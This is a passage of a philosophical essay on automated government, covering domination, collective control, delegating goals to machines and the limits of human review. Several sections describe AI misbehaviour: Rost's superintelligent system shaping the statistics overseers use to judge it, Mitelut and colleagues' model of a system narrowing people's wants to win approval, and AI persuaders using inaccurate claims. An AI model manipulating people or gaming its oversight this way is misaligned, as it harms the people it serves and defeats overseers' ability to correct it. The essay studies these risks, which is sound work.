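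Premise 1 is controversial. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that how much such power reduces our freedom depends on how likely someone is to interfere. On their view, a master who will certainly never interfere takes away very little freedom. Luck (2025), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies to Sparrow differently. He compares a friendly super-AI with God and suggests that domination by such an AI might not be so bad. An all-powerful God could interfere with anyone at will, and many believers don't regard this as a misfortune. But they also tend to think that God is perfectly good by nature, which no engineer can promise about a machine.

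It is also unclear whether a machine can dominate anyone. Pettit held in 1997 that only an agent, such as a person or an organised group, can dominate, not a mere system or network. The answer may therefore depend on whether the machine is an agent.

If a small council can rewrite the governor's program, the council dominates everyone else, however mechanical the program is. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) similarly argue in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that if an AI's built-in values coerce its users, the main coercer is whoever chose those values, and the AI is only the means. They compare this to an abusive partner who limits what someone can do with her bank account.

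Now suppose that nobody can rewrite the program, but the machine forms plans and changes them as it learns. Whether it dominates people depends on what counts as an agent. Christian List and Pettit later gave the example of a simple robot that keeps cylinders upright, which they counted as an agent because it detects how things are and acts to change them. By that standard, the machine would be an agent even if it had no feelings. If it could also close any hospital whenever it judged this best, it would be hard to deny that it dominated the people who used those hospitals.

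In a third case, the machine follows fixed rules that nobody can change, including the machine itself. It has no choice about whether to interfere, so it is more like a harsh climate than a master. Pettit doesn't count natural obstacles as domination, though they reduce people's options. People under this machine might have no master, but they still couldn't revise their society's goals. A critic can therefore show that people have lost rational control without showing that anyone or anything dominates them, so premise 5 of the argument against automated government doesn't depend on whether machines can dominate.

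### Whether people value control for itself

An instrumentalist can still ask why people should mind lacking control if they are ruled well. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick used a thought experiment to test whether people want anything besides good experiences. He imagined that scientists could float you in a tank and stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, and you wouldn't know you were in the tank. Nozick thought we would have reason to refuse, partly because we want to do things and not just feel as if we were doing them.

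Refusals to enter Nozick's machine are weaker evidence than they seem, because people may refuse partly out of attachment to the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine they had been living in such a machine all along and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, about half chose to stay.

The experience machine also differs from a machine governor in that people under the governor really would write novels and make friends. Nozick briefly describes something closer to the governor, a "result machine" that produces in the world whatever result you would have produced. What disturbed him most about such machines was "their living of our lives for us".

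Even so, Nozick's examples concern individuals. A woman who chooses her own work, friends and religion may direct her life just as much whether a parliament or a machine sets the interest rate. In a country of ten million voters, her vote will almost never change the outcome. People who value directing their own lives may not value governing together, and some might gladly give up elections for more free time. To defend premise 1 as a claim about what matters, a critic needs a separate reason to value collective control.

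Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem*, mentions one possible reason why good rule might not be enough without control. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists control over one's environment, including the right to political participation, among ten capabilities that are part of a good and dignified life. She values these capabilities as ends, not only as means.

Nyholm himself doubts that control is always good, because its value depends on who is controlling whom or what. People often admire self-control for its own sake, but think it wrong in itself to control another adult. More control can also be less safe. In an example he takes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a passenger orders a self-driving car to stop on a motorway, and the car may cause a crash if it obeys instantly.

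Rational control over society involves both kinds of control that Nyholm distinguishes, self-control and control over others. A people that governs itself exercises a kind of self-control, and Nyholm allows that groups can do this. But the majority also controls the people it outvoted. Anyone who defends collective control as a form of self-control therefore has to explain why the outvoted should see it that way. One answer is that they had an equal say and can reopen the question later.

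Nyholm also describes a dilemma about machines that are persons, or that look and behave like them. Losing control over such a machine might be dangerous, but having complete control over it would mean that one person controls another, or would symbolise this. He doubts that robots will become persons and mostly worries about what controlling humanlike ones would symbolise. A governing program with no human form would raise this problem only if it really were a person.

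A critic replied the following year that we neither need nor should want complete control over people or AI systems. Considerable control is enough, and it isn't always wrong to have it over another adult. Employers and heads of research projects, for example, direct the people who work for them within the limits of their roles. This reply fits well with rational control, which never required control of every detail. A defender of the machine governor might also use it, since a machine could have a limited role in directing citizens. But leaving a society is much harder than resigning from a job, which an employee can usually do.

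### Choosing the machine's values

Even people who want a machine to govern have to decide what it should aim at. Steingrüber and Baum ask whether experts in ethics or the people affected should choose an AI's values. Reasonable people disagree about ethics, and about whether it has correct answers, so nobody can justify a choice just by proving it right. Supporters of a democratic choice hope to justify it by giving everyone affected a say.

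They might argue that a large group is more likely to find the right answer. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, if each voter is more likely than not to pick the better of two options, and they judge independently, a bigger electorate is more reliable. If each voter is right 55 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right over 99 per cent of the time. But if each voter is right only 45 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 16 per cent of the time. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters rarely meet the theorem's conditions, and that a panel of experts could use the theorem too. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, which people disagree about.

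Supporters could argue instead that a choice by experts would coerce everyone else. Steingrüber and Baum think these supporters would have to establish four claims: that an AI's values can coerce its users, that this coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic process could justify it, and that a process led by experts could not avoid it. None of these is easy. For example, an AI shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce anyone who can easily use another assistant or go to a shop. Democratic procedures also need rules about who votes and how, which people can disagree about.

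Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with public participation, along with safeguards against AI monopolies. Those safeguards are hard to reproduce across a whole society. Someone who dislikes a shopping assistant can switch to another, but a machine that allocates all of a country's water has no competitor. Switching is the easiest way to avoid coercion, and it is unavailable where the machine has the most power, so the case for giving everyone a say is stronger there.

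### Rule by a much more capable mind

Rost asks whether existing theories of authority would still work if the ruler were far more capable than the people it ruled. He imagines a superintelligent system with a limited job, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions could suspend or replace the system and would have to renew its mandate periodically. He assumes the system at least tries to do its job.

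Central banks are a useful comparison because they also know more than the politicians who oversee them. If one check fails, for example because a bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its leaders, compare inflation with the target and appoint someone else. Rost argues that a large enough gap in ability would weaken all these checks together, since each requires overseers who can judge the institution's performance for themselves.

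He thinks the philosopher Joseph Raz offers the most promising defence of such a system. For Raz, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People don't have to understand its reasoning, as long as they can check its record. But a very capable system could influence the statistics that make up its record.

Rost finds a regress in the instrumentalist's position too. To know that the system governs well, people need to evaluate it independently, which requires good measures of its results. But they may need the system's own abilities to tell whether those measures capture what matters. A hospital program might cut waiting times by discouraging sick people from applying, and a more capable one might do something similar that people could not detect. The benevolent machine governor avoids this problem only because we assume in the thought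 experiment that it governs well, and people living under a real one would not have that assurance.

Part of Rost's result, that the usual checks fail under a "radical" gap in ability, is true by definition, because he calls a gap radical once overseers can no longer judge the system well enough for those checks to work. Whether any real machine would create such a gap is a separate question. He also distinguishes reasoning that people can't yet inspect, a problem better tools might solve, from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access. His strongest conclusion about legitimacy depends on the second kind.

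In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) raises the separate problem that people might reject even a perfectly benevolent AI. He uses "legitimacy" to mean the widespread belief that those in power rule rightfully. Social media companies made it much easier to publish and organise, yet many people still questioned why a few firms should set the rules for online speech. Public belief doesn't settle who has a right to rule, since people have sometimes accepted terrible governments. But an instrumentalist has to take it into account, because a governor will produce worse results when its subjects ignore its instructions.

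### What an instrumentalist and a republican would require

An instrumentalist would want evidence that the machine governs better than the available alternatives, gathered by people who don't rely on the machine's own figures. She would want to compare regions that use it with similar regions that don't, and to replace it if something better came along. She would therefore keep some human control, but only as protection against failure. If the machine became reliable enough, and keeping that control did more harm than good, she would have no reason to keep it.

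A republican in Pettit's tradition could accept a machine that makes most decisions, but only if citizens shared effective control over it as equals. They would need to be able to contest its decisions and force it to change course without relying on the goodwill of the machine or its owners. A republican would also want to divide the machine's power. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) describes how the founders of the United States relied on friction between human institutions to resist concentrated authority. An official who thinks an eviction order is unjust can refuse to sign it, but a program that issues the orders itself removes that chance. A republican might therefore keep such officials even if they slowed decisions down.

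The instrumentalist and the republican would disagree most sharply if people often made bad decisions when they overruled the machine. Suppose an elected assembly overrules it ten times in a decade, and independent auditors conclude that eight of those decisions led to additional deaths. The instrumentalist would probably restrict the assembly's power to the kinds of case where overruling the machine had helped. The republican would try to give the assembly better advice and might accept some limits that voters could later remove, but he would not let the machine decide when people may overrule it.

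## Whether people can set the goals and leave the rest to machines

The instrumentalist and the republican might both accept a division of labour in which people choose the ends through politics and machines find the means. Britain has divided responsibility for monetary policy in roughly this way since the late 1990s. The government sets an inflation target, and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. Defenders of automated government would extend the arrangement to everything else. An assembly would set targets for river cleanliness, food prices and hospital waiting times, and a program would work out how to meet them.

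If people could set the goals and leave the rest to machines, premise 2 of the argument against automated government would be false, because a system could run natural and social processes without choosing between goals. But the goals people set may leave some conflicts unresolved, and the system would then have to settle them. The system may also change what people want, so the goals they set might no longer be their own.

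### Habermas's three models

Jürgen Habermas described three ways for science and politics to work together in his 1963 essay "The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion". *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance* (Sager, 2007) summarises them. In the decisionist model, politicians who know little science dominate a professional administration. In the technocratic model, a specialised and scientifically informed administration dominates the politicians. In the pragmatist model, the two work together without a hierarchy.

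The defenders' division of labour is decisionist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* explains that decisionism assumes political values are subjective and that argument cannot bring people to agree on them. On this view, leaders can only choose between values or add up everyone's preferences. If one voter wants wetlands and another wants farms, their disagreement is like one over tea and coffee, and people need only give the machine the total for each side.

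Technocrats go further and treat the main goals, such as growth and stability, as given, a view of politics that Habermas called an ideology. But a program designed to maximise growth needs a way to measure it, and somebody has to decide whether to count the fish in a river or only the water that farmers buy.

Habermas thought that discussion could change people's goals, which both models treat as fixed beforehand. People often find out what they want by learning what is possible and what other people would lose. For example, a town might ask for a bypass, discover that every route crosses a school playing field, and realise that its real aim was to have fewer lorries. In the pragmatist model, which Habermas took from John Dewey, politicians' aims guide the experts' research, and the politicians then reconsider their aims in light of the results. The exchange also has to draw on what the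 public thinks it needs, so Habermas held that only this model is necessarily connected with democracy. It is also the only one in which reason helps to choose the ends, since decisionists think reason has no role in that choice and technocrats think there is no choice to make.

If people form their goals partly by working out the means, then leaving all the means to a machine makes them worse at setting goals, even if the machine follows its orders perfectly. A defender of this division of labour could reply that the machine can contribute to the discussion. For example, it might show an assembly within minutes what fifty routes for a bypass would cost. That could work well, but it is the pragmatist model with a machine as the expert, and people would no longer be leaving the means to the machine.

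There is a little evidence on how the three models perform. Sager surveyed the Swiss cantons about their policies for preventing alcohol abuse. Cantons where administrators dominated had broad and adequate policy designs, while cantons where either scientists or politicians had a lot of influence did better at delivering services. Overall, cantons did best when administrators dominated and had close ties to scientists. This favours something close to technocracy, at least in one policy field in one country. But Sager measured how well cantons designed and delivered their policies, and a canton could do well on both while pursuing aims that its voters had never discussed.

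### Serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas distinguished serving a purpose from having one, which helps those who think people can set the goals and leave the rest to machines. Wiener and two colleagues had argued in 1943 that a torpedo that steers itself towards its target behaves purposefully. In a critique of cybernetics published in 1953, Jonas replied that the torpedo serves the purpose of the people who launched it but has nothing at stake itself. An animal has purposes of its own because it must keep finding food to stay alive, and connecting a sensor to a motor doesn't create such a need.

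If Jonas is right, a machine that manages a river has no wishes that could compete with ours. It doesn't want the farms to do well, so if it favours them, it must be serving someone else's purpose. Jonas's standard is stricter than List and Pettit's, which even a simple robot could meet.

But premise 2 doesn't require the machine to have purposes, since even a coin toss can settle a conflict. The machine may be serving an engineer's purpose if it uses a default value the engineer set years ago and forgot, or no one's purpose if the value came from a statistical procedure that nobody examined.

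### An invented example: the reservoir

Suppose that a program controls a reservoir that supplies both farms and wetlands. The example is invented, and so are its numbers. The program scores each plan from 0 to 100 on how well it serves each goal. Plan A gets 80 for irrigation and 40 for wetlands, while plan B gets 60 and 70. To combine the scores, the program gives irrigation a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and gives wetlands the remaining 1 − *w*:

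- Plan A: 80*w* + 40(1 − *w*) = 40 + 40*w*
- Plan B: 60*w* + 70(1 − *w*) = 70 − 10*w*

The two plans have equal totals when 40 + 40*w* = 70 − 10*w*, which gives *w* = 0.6. Plan B scores higher at a weight of 0.5, 65 to 60, and plan A scores higher at 0.7, 68 to 63.

We cannot work out from hydrology whether *w* should be 0.5 or 0.7. Choosing plan A means giving up 30 wetland points to gain 20 irrigation points, and whether an irrigation point is worth at least one and a half wetland points is a political decision that people can make. An assembly could hear from farmers and birdwatchers, vote for 0.5 and leave the program to operate the sluices. As long as the assembly can also change the number later, it has delegated the work without letting the program choose between its goals. Premise 2 is false of this reservoir if the two scores cover everything people care about.

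However, the way the engineers score the plans can also change which one wins. Suppose they decide to measure the health of the wetlands by counting birds and ignoring fish. Plan A still scores 40, but plan B falls from 70 to 50. Plan B's total is now 50 + 10*w*, and plan A wins whenever *w* is above one third. The assembly voted for a weight of 0.5, and although that hasn't changed, the engineers' choice of measure has switched the program's decision from plan B to plan A, by 60 to 55.

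Some preferences also can't be expressed as a weight. Suppose we keep the original scores and add a plan C, with 63 for irrigation and 64 for wetlands. Its total is 64 − *w*, which is below the better of the other two totals at every value of *w*. (At 0.6, it gets 63.4, while plans A and B both get 64.) So the program will never choose plan C. But plan C's lower score is 63, compared with 60 for plan B and 40 for plan A. An assembly that cared most about whichever side did worse would choose plan C, and would have to change the formula to get it.

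Finally, a case may arise that nobody thought of. For example, a severe drought could expose the cemetery of a village that the reservoir flooded decades ago, and families could ask the authorities to keep the graves under water. The program has weights only for irrigation and wetlands, which already add up to 1, so the graves would have a weight of zero even though nobody decided that they were worth nothing.

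A defender can plan for this by having the program stop and ask when it meets something new. The program would have to recognise the case as new, which is difficult if its sensors only measure water. It would also need instructions for the meantime, because a drought would continue until the assembly's next session. The assembly could decide in advance that the program must hold the water level steady for ten days while members meet. So if someone notices the graves, people can make even the default choice themselves.

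For a single reservoir, the division of labour can work if people control the weights, the scores, the formula and the rule for exceptions. For a whole economy, an assembly with twenty goals could in principle weigh them against each other with nineteen numbers, since the weights must add up to 1. But the same numbers would have to apply in every situation, and people may care far more about a wetland if it is the last one in the region, or about cheap bread in a year of high unemployment. The more the weights depend on circumstances, the more of them the system has to fill in by itself. Premise 2 should be judged by how many of the conflicts that matter to people this leaves to the system.

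### Ellul and Winner on means and ends

In the reservoir example, people's preferences stay fixed while the machine works, but some critics of technology doubt that they would. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the boldest version of this claim in a 1954 book translated as *The Technological Society*. He thought that "technique" had come to select its own ends. By "technique" he meant all the methods people have developed for achieving the greatest efficiency in any field, including administration and advertising as well as machinery. He argued that once someone has calculated which method is most efficient, people have no real choice left, because anyone who prefers a less efficient method looks irrational and soon loses to competitors who use the best one.

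Ellul's claim is wrong as a point of logic. Efficiency does rule out a plan that scores 55 for irrigation and 35 for wetlands, because plan A is better on both. But efficiency is no basis for choosing between plan A and plan B, because each is better for a different purpose. The claim makes more sense as sociology, since a country may feel forced to adopt a technique because its rivals have, whatever its people want. Even so, people sometimes refuse. In a 1978 referendum, Austrians narrowly voted against switching on the nuclear power station their country had built at Zwentendorf.

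Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) uses the term "reverse adaptation" for changing human ends to fit the technical means available. Winner described how a large technical system can come to influence the politicians who regulate it, look for missions that suit its capacities, and promote the needs it serves. For example, a space agency that has landed people on the moon still has its rockets and engineers, so it looks for another goal that requires them.

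Something similar could happen at the reservoir without any lobbying. If the program measures water flow every minute but gets a bird count only once a year, officials will find it easier to set targets for flow. Over time, they may talk about the health of the wetlands as if it were the same as the flow.

Changing ends to suit means is not always a mistake. Someone who gives up on an impossible goal is being sensible, and the town that dropped its bypass was learning something. To call a change reverse adaptation in a bad sense, we would need to know whether other means could have served the old goal, and whether anybody compared them before the goal changed. Winner's concept can help us recognize such changes, but it isn't evidence of how often they happen.

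### Systems that do what people intend

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that building machines to follow people's intentions could make the problem worse. An intent-aligned system picks the action it predicts people will approve of, given what they intend. But people's intentions depend partly on what happens to them, including what the system does. It might therefore be easier for a very capable system to simplify what people want than to satisfy complicated wants. People might not notice, because they can still feel in control after they have lost it.

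The incentive in this argument depends on how far ahead the system plans. A system that optimises for approval over many years will score higher if it makes people easier to please, but one that optimises only for satisfying today's request gains nothing by changing tomorrow's requests. Mitelut and colleagues think harm can arise without such planning, and use simulations to show how.

In the first simulation, a person chooses at random between four options. The options pay 1, 4, 10 and 100, with probabilities of 100, 25, 10 and 1 per cent, so each is worth 1 on average. An AI system observes 10,000 choices and keeps a running estimate of each option's value. It should have no preference, but because the payoffs vary by chance, one option has the highest estimate at any given moment. Across ten runs, the system preferred the four options 23, 28, 31 and 18 per cent of the time.

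The researchers then let the person's values drift at random, to represent the influence of the wider world. Without an AI system, the person kept choosing all four options about equally often. Next, the researchers added a system that recommended whichever option it estimated the person valued most. Each recommendation slightly raised the value of that option to the person, by an amount only 1/200 the size of the random influence. After 10,000 steps, the person almost always chose the same option. When the researchers stopped the system from updating its estimate of the person's values, the person's choices still narrowed, but less.

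A rough calculation shows how such a small nudge can matter. Suppose that at each step a random influence moves a value up or down by 1. Many of these movements cancel out, so after 10,000 steps the value will typically have moved about 100, the square root of 10,000. A nudge of 0.005 per step, always in the same direction, would add up to 50. After 40,000 steps both would come to about 200, and after that the nudge would have the larger effect.

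The simulation shows that a tiny influence can narrow people's choices if it keeps pushing the same way, even when the system is truthful and knows exactly what they value. It doesn't show that real systems do this, because Mitelut and colleagues built the influence into the model. Every recommendation makes the recommended option more attractive, and the simulated person never gets bored, asks a friend or becomes suspicious. The model also contains only one person with four options, and no political institutions. Since all four options start out equally good, losing three of them is bad only if having options is valuable in itself, as it is under the researchers' definition of agency.

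Their remedy is to give AI systems a separate objective that penalises any action that reduces people's future options. In another simulation, they capped how far the system could change the value of an option, and the options survived, a result they call trivial. They also think AI systems will increasingly have to judge the effects on human agency themselves, because people won't be able to, and they suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting point. This is hard to reconcile with people setting the goals. Somebody would have to decide which options to protect and how much wealth to give up for them, and that seems to be the kind of choice that was supposed to stay with politics.

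### Evidence from experiments on persuasion

Whether machines can shift what people want is partly an empirical question. The best evidence so far comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, released in June 2026 and later extended. The paper reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

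The human persuaders had every encouragement. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, and the best persuaders could win £1,000. The canvassers came from a professional fundraising firm. The AI systems still did better than all of them:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
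|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more on average, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more.

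The AI's advantage seems to come from how many factual claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as a debater's, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier research in which factual detail also made AI more persuasive, and conflicting findings on whether tailoring messages to the individual helps. If factual detail matters more than tailoring, a system may not need to know much about a voter to change her mind. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were very bad at telling when their partner was making things up.

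However, most of the effect wore off. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People who had donated more after talking to the AI were no longer detectably more generous four and a half months later.

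These results are strong evidence that AI can change people's opinions for a while, and weaker evidence that it can change their goals. Someone persuaded to support a rent policy may have always wanted affordable housing and only changed her mind about how to achieve it. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade, and nobody would knowingly give that instruction to a program that manages a reservoir. The participants were also paid to talk with a stranger. But most had only a few such conversations, whereas people might deal with a governing system every day for decades. The researchers don't know whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or build up. If they did, even a remaining shift of 1.9 points could matter.

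The study also gives some support to Wiener's view that the public may lose control to other people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever builds the most persuasive systems could decide which positions the systems can be used to argue for, and so gain influence even if every campaign had equal access.

### Other influences on what people want

Defenders of the division of labour can reply that people's wants have never been free from outside influence. Laws against smoking in restaurants changed what people expect from a meal out. Advertisers sell people things they had never thought of wanting, and ministers pick up goals from their advisers. Mitelut and colleagues accept much of this. They argue that biology, childhood and society always shape human intentions, and they regard our openness to persuasion as a useful product of evolution. Hackenburg and colleagues add that much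 existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, so AI might improve on it.

This reply defeats the idea that a goal is ours only if nothing influenced it. But rational control only requires that people can revise their goals for reasons they can examine. Opponents of a smoking ban can campaign against it because it is public, but it's harder to campaign against a thousand small changes in how a program describes the options. Influences also tend to compete. One newspaper supports the dam and another opposes it, so their effects partly cancel out, much like the random influences in the simulation. A single system that advises everybody could push in one direction for years without opposition. So the reply is convincing where there are several independent systems and a free press, but much less convincing where one system has replaced them.

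### What a review of goals must include

Defenders can also propose that people review their goals at intervals. The assembly might set the weight on irrigation for five years, after which it would lapse unless members renewed it. This seems a good idea, but members could keep holding these votes without ever reconsidering the weight. Later evidence on how often human reviewers simply approve what a machine recommends is another reason for caution.

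A real review would have to cover everything that can change the decision. In the reservoir example, that means the weight, but also how the engineers measure wetlands, which formula combines the scores, and what the program leaves out. Members would also need to see both the plans the program rejected and those it never generated, because otherwise nobody would tell them about plan C.

They would need information that doesn't come from the system, such as their own bird counts and evidence from valleys that other people manage differently. The persuasion experiments also suggest limiting how much text the system can send them. A program that sent every member a hundred well-written pages the night before the vote might win through volume alone. Short submissions, opposing advisers and a gap of a few months between the briefing and the vote would probably reduce this advantage, though no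 one has tested them in a real assembly.

Members should also compare the present goals with much older ones. In the rough calculation above, a steady nudge adds up to only 0.5 over 100 steps, while random influences typically move the value by about 10. An assembly that looked back only to its last review would see nothing unusual, however often it met. Over 40,000 steps, though, the nudge adds up to 200. A written record of what people wanted twenty years ago, and why, gives reviewers a chance to spot a change too slow to notice at the time. Reviewers could then ask whether people still accept the new goal after learning how they came to hold it.

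Asking people whether they feel in control would not be enough if they can lose control and still feel that they have it. It would be better to give those who are losing out the right to put a question on the agenda, because they have the most reason to notice that something has changed. The families at the reservoir could then force the assembly to debate the graves, even if the program had no score for the graves and most members had never heard of the village. The assembly's vote would also have to bind the program, because if the assembly can only make a recommendation, the program still makes the decision.

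## Whether people can understand and correct what they have delegated

An assembly can vote for clean rivers and cheap bread without knowing how the program is carrying out its instructions. According to Premise 3 of the argument against automated government, people will not find out, because the program's decisions will become more than they can assess. To correct a mistake, though, people need not only to understand it but also to have a response that would fix it and the power to use that response. In two public scandals, one in Australia and one in the Netherlands, some people understood what was going wrong years before anyone with enough power stopped it.

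### Ashby's law

A controller needs requisite variety, meaning enough different responses. W. Ross Ashby proved this in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), where he treated control as a game played on a table. Each row is a disturbance, each column is a response the controller can make, and each cell is the outcome. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a controller who always gave the same response would get a different outcome for every disturbance.

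If there are 12 kinds of disturbance and 3 responses, the controller can produce any particular outcome for at most 3 of the disturbances, because that outcome appears at most once in each column. Dealing with all 12 therefore leaves at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes, however well she plays. In general, *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* outcomes. Ashby usually measured variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction, so the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses.

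Suppose the 12 disturbances are ways a benefits program can go wrong, and a supervisor can only approve a decision, refuse it or send it back. If only one outcome is acceptable, she can reach it for at most 3 of the 12.

Ashby pointed out that his law doesn't depend on experiment. It is a fact about tables, so no invention can break it. But a real benefits office often won't resemble the table, and whether it does is an empirical question. Ashby also considered tables in which an outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, which lowers the minimum to *r*/(*kc*). If each of the supervisor's responses could correct 4 kinds of mistake, 3 responses might be enough for all 12. For example, "keep paying her until we've sorted this out" works equally well for a misread payslip and a case of mistaken identity. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference entry, adds that buffers can absorb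 disturbances without any response, and that a bacterium with only two actions copes with a varied environment.

Ashby's law implies that overseers need responses that cover the mistakes that matter, not that they must understand every decision a machine makes. A few general powers, such as suspending a rule or reversing a whole batch of decisions, may cover many of these mistakes.

### How many mistakes a check can find

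Overseers also have to find the mistakes. If an agency's program makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, it makes 100 errors a day. Officials who check 200 decisions at random will find 2 of those errors on average, assuming they recognise every error they see, and the other 98 will go through. On about 13 per cent of days they will find none. The agency probably bought the program to avoid employing more staff, and checking every decision, at ten minutes each, would take more than 200 people working full-time.

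Random checks are much better at monitoring the program than at protecting individuals. Over ten days the officials should find about 20 errors, and if the error rate doubled they should find about 40, which would be hard to miss. They could then suspend the program without understanding its code. But they might not notice that the errors all affected the same sort of person, since two errors a day can easily seem random.

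Appeals can find more errors. If half of the 100 people who get a wrong decision each day appealed, the agency would hear about 50 errors a day instead of 2, from people who know their own circumstances. But appeals only work if people realise the decision was wrong and can show it, and almost nobody appeals against a mistake in their own favour.

### Bainbridge's ironies and automation bias

These sums are for an alert official, and automation makes alertness hard to maintain. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed industrial plants and aircraft where a computer ran the process and a human operator watched over it. Designers often wanted to remove the operator because people are unreliable, but they left her the tasks they didn't know how to automate. These tend to be hard, and she gets less practice at them than before.

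Watching for rare faults is close to impossible for people. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls may also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to manage.

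Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot follow them in real time, and when she disagrees, it isn't clear whether to trust her or the computer. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her remedies included making the computer decide by methods and at a speed that the operator could follow, even if this was less efficient, and letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift.

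Bainbridge thought that the more advanced a control system was, the more crucial the operator's contribution might be. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further and treats the variability of human performance as an asset, without which few of the usual safety measures would work. An official who departs from the procedure may be making a mistake, or she may be the only person who has noticed that the procedure doesn't fit the situation.

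Automation bias is the tendency to give too much weight to what a machine reports, even against other evidence. Automation complacency is paying less attention because the machine seems reliable. The New Atlantis' *The Tools of Their Tools*, a review of Nicholas Carr's book *The Glass Cage*, describes both. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* lost the signal from its satellite navigation antenna, drifted off course for more than thirty hours despite clear signs that the system had failed, and ran aground. According to Carr, both problems tend to get worse as automation improves. An official who has seen a program get 99 decisions right has good reason to trust the hundredth, so she is likely to miss an error in it.

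### Studies of human review

Many governments have nevertheless made human review their main safeguard. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 policy documents that called for it, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. He concluded from the research then available that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. He also thought the policies did harm, because they made faulty programs look acceptable and let agencies and software companies shift blame onto the officials doing the review.

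Later evidence is more mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports laboratory experiments in which advice from an algorithm had only a modest effect. In one, participants changed their predictions in 7 per cent of cases. In another, people who saw the algorithm's recommendations predicted better than people who didn't, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. Real judges in one experiment followed the recommendations of a pretrial risk score 70 per cent of the time. Several recent studies found that people often override the machine, so blind obedience is not the only danger.

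But a person who overrides a machine can make its decisions worse. Suppose a program gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a judge overrides it 30 times. Even if she catches all 10 errors, she also reverses 20 correct decisions, so only 80 are now right. We therefore can't tell how good a reviewer is from how often she disagrees with the program. A 2025 study of 62 judges, which *Man and machine* also describes, found that some did outperform the algorithm, perhaps because they were better than the others at picking out what mattered in information the algorithm didn't have.

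The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a randomised trial in an American child protection agency (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*). Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Workers could ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of decisions. In the sample of 4,681, children for whom the score was available had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

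The workers used their own judgment as well as the score. Their notes suggest that the score freed them to concentrate on things it left out, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score probably also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This comparison is less certain because the law and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so the researchers had to model one. The trial was part of a research programme led by two people, one of whom had developed the tool with colleagues.

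Conditions in this agency were unusually good for review because the workers had information that the algorithm lacked, knew what went into the score, and discussed each case with colleagues. An official working alone from the same file the program used is in a much weaker position. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, warn that review can become a formality when people have too many cases and too little time. They think a person's formal involvement matters less than whether she has the time, information and incentives to disagree.

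So premise 3 looks plausible for a lone official who faces a stream of automated decisions, but the child protection trial showed that review does not always fail. We cannot infer from either result whether a whole government can correct an automated scheme once it has gone wrong.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. The program compared the tax office's record of people's annual income with the income they had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight. When the two didn't match, the program could spread the annual figure evenly over the year.

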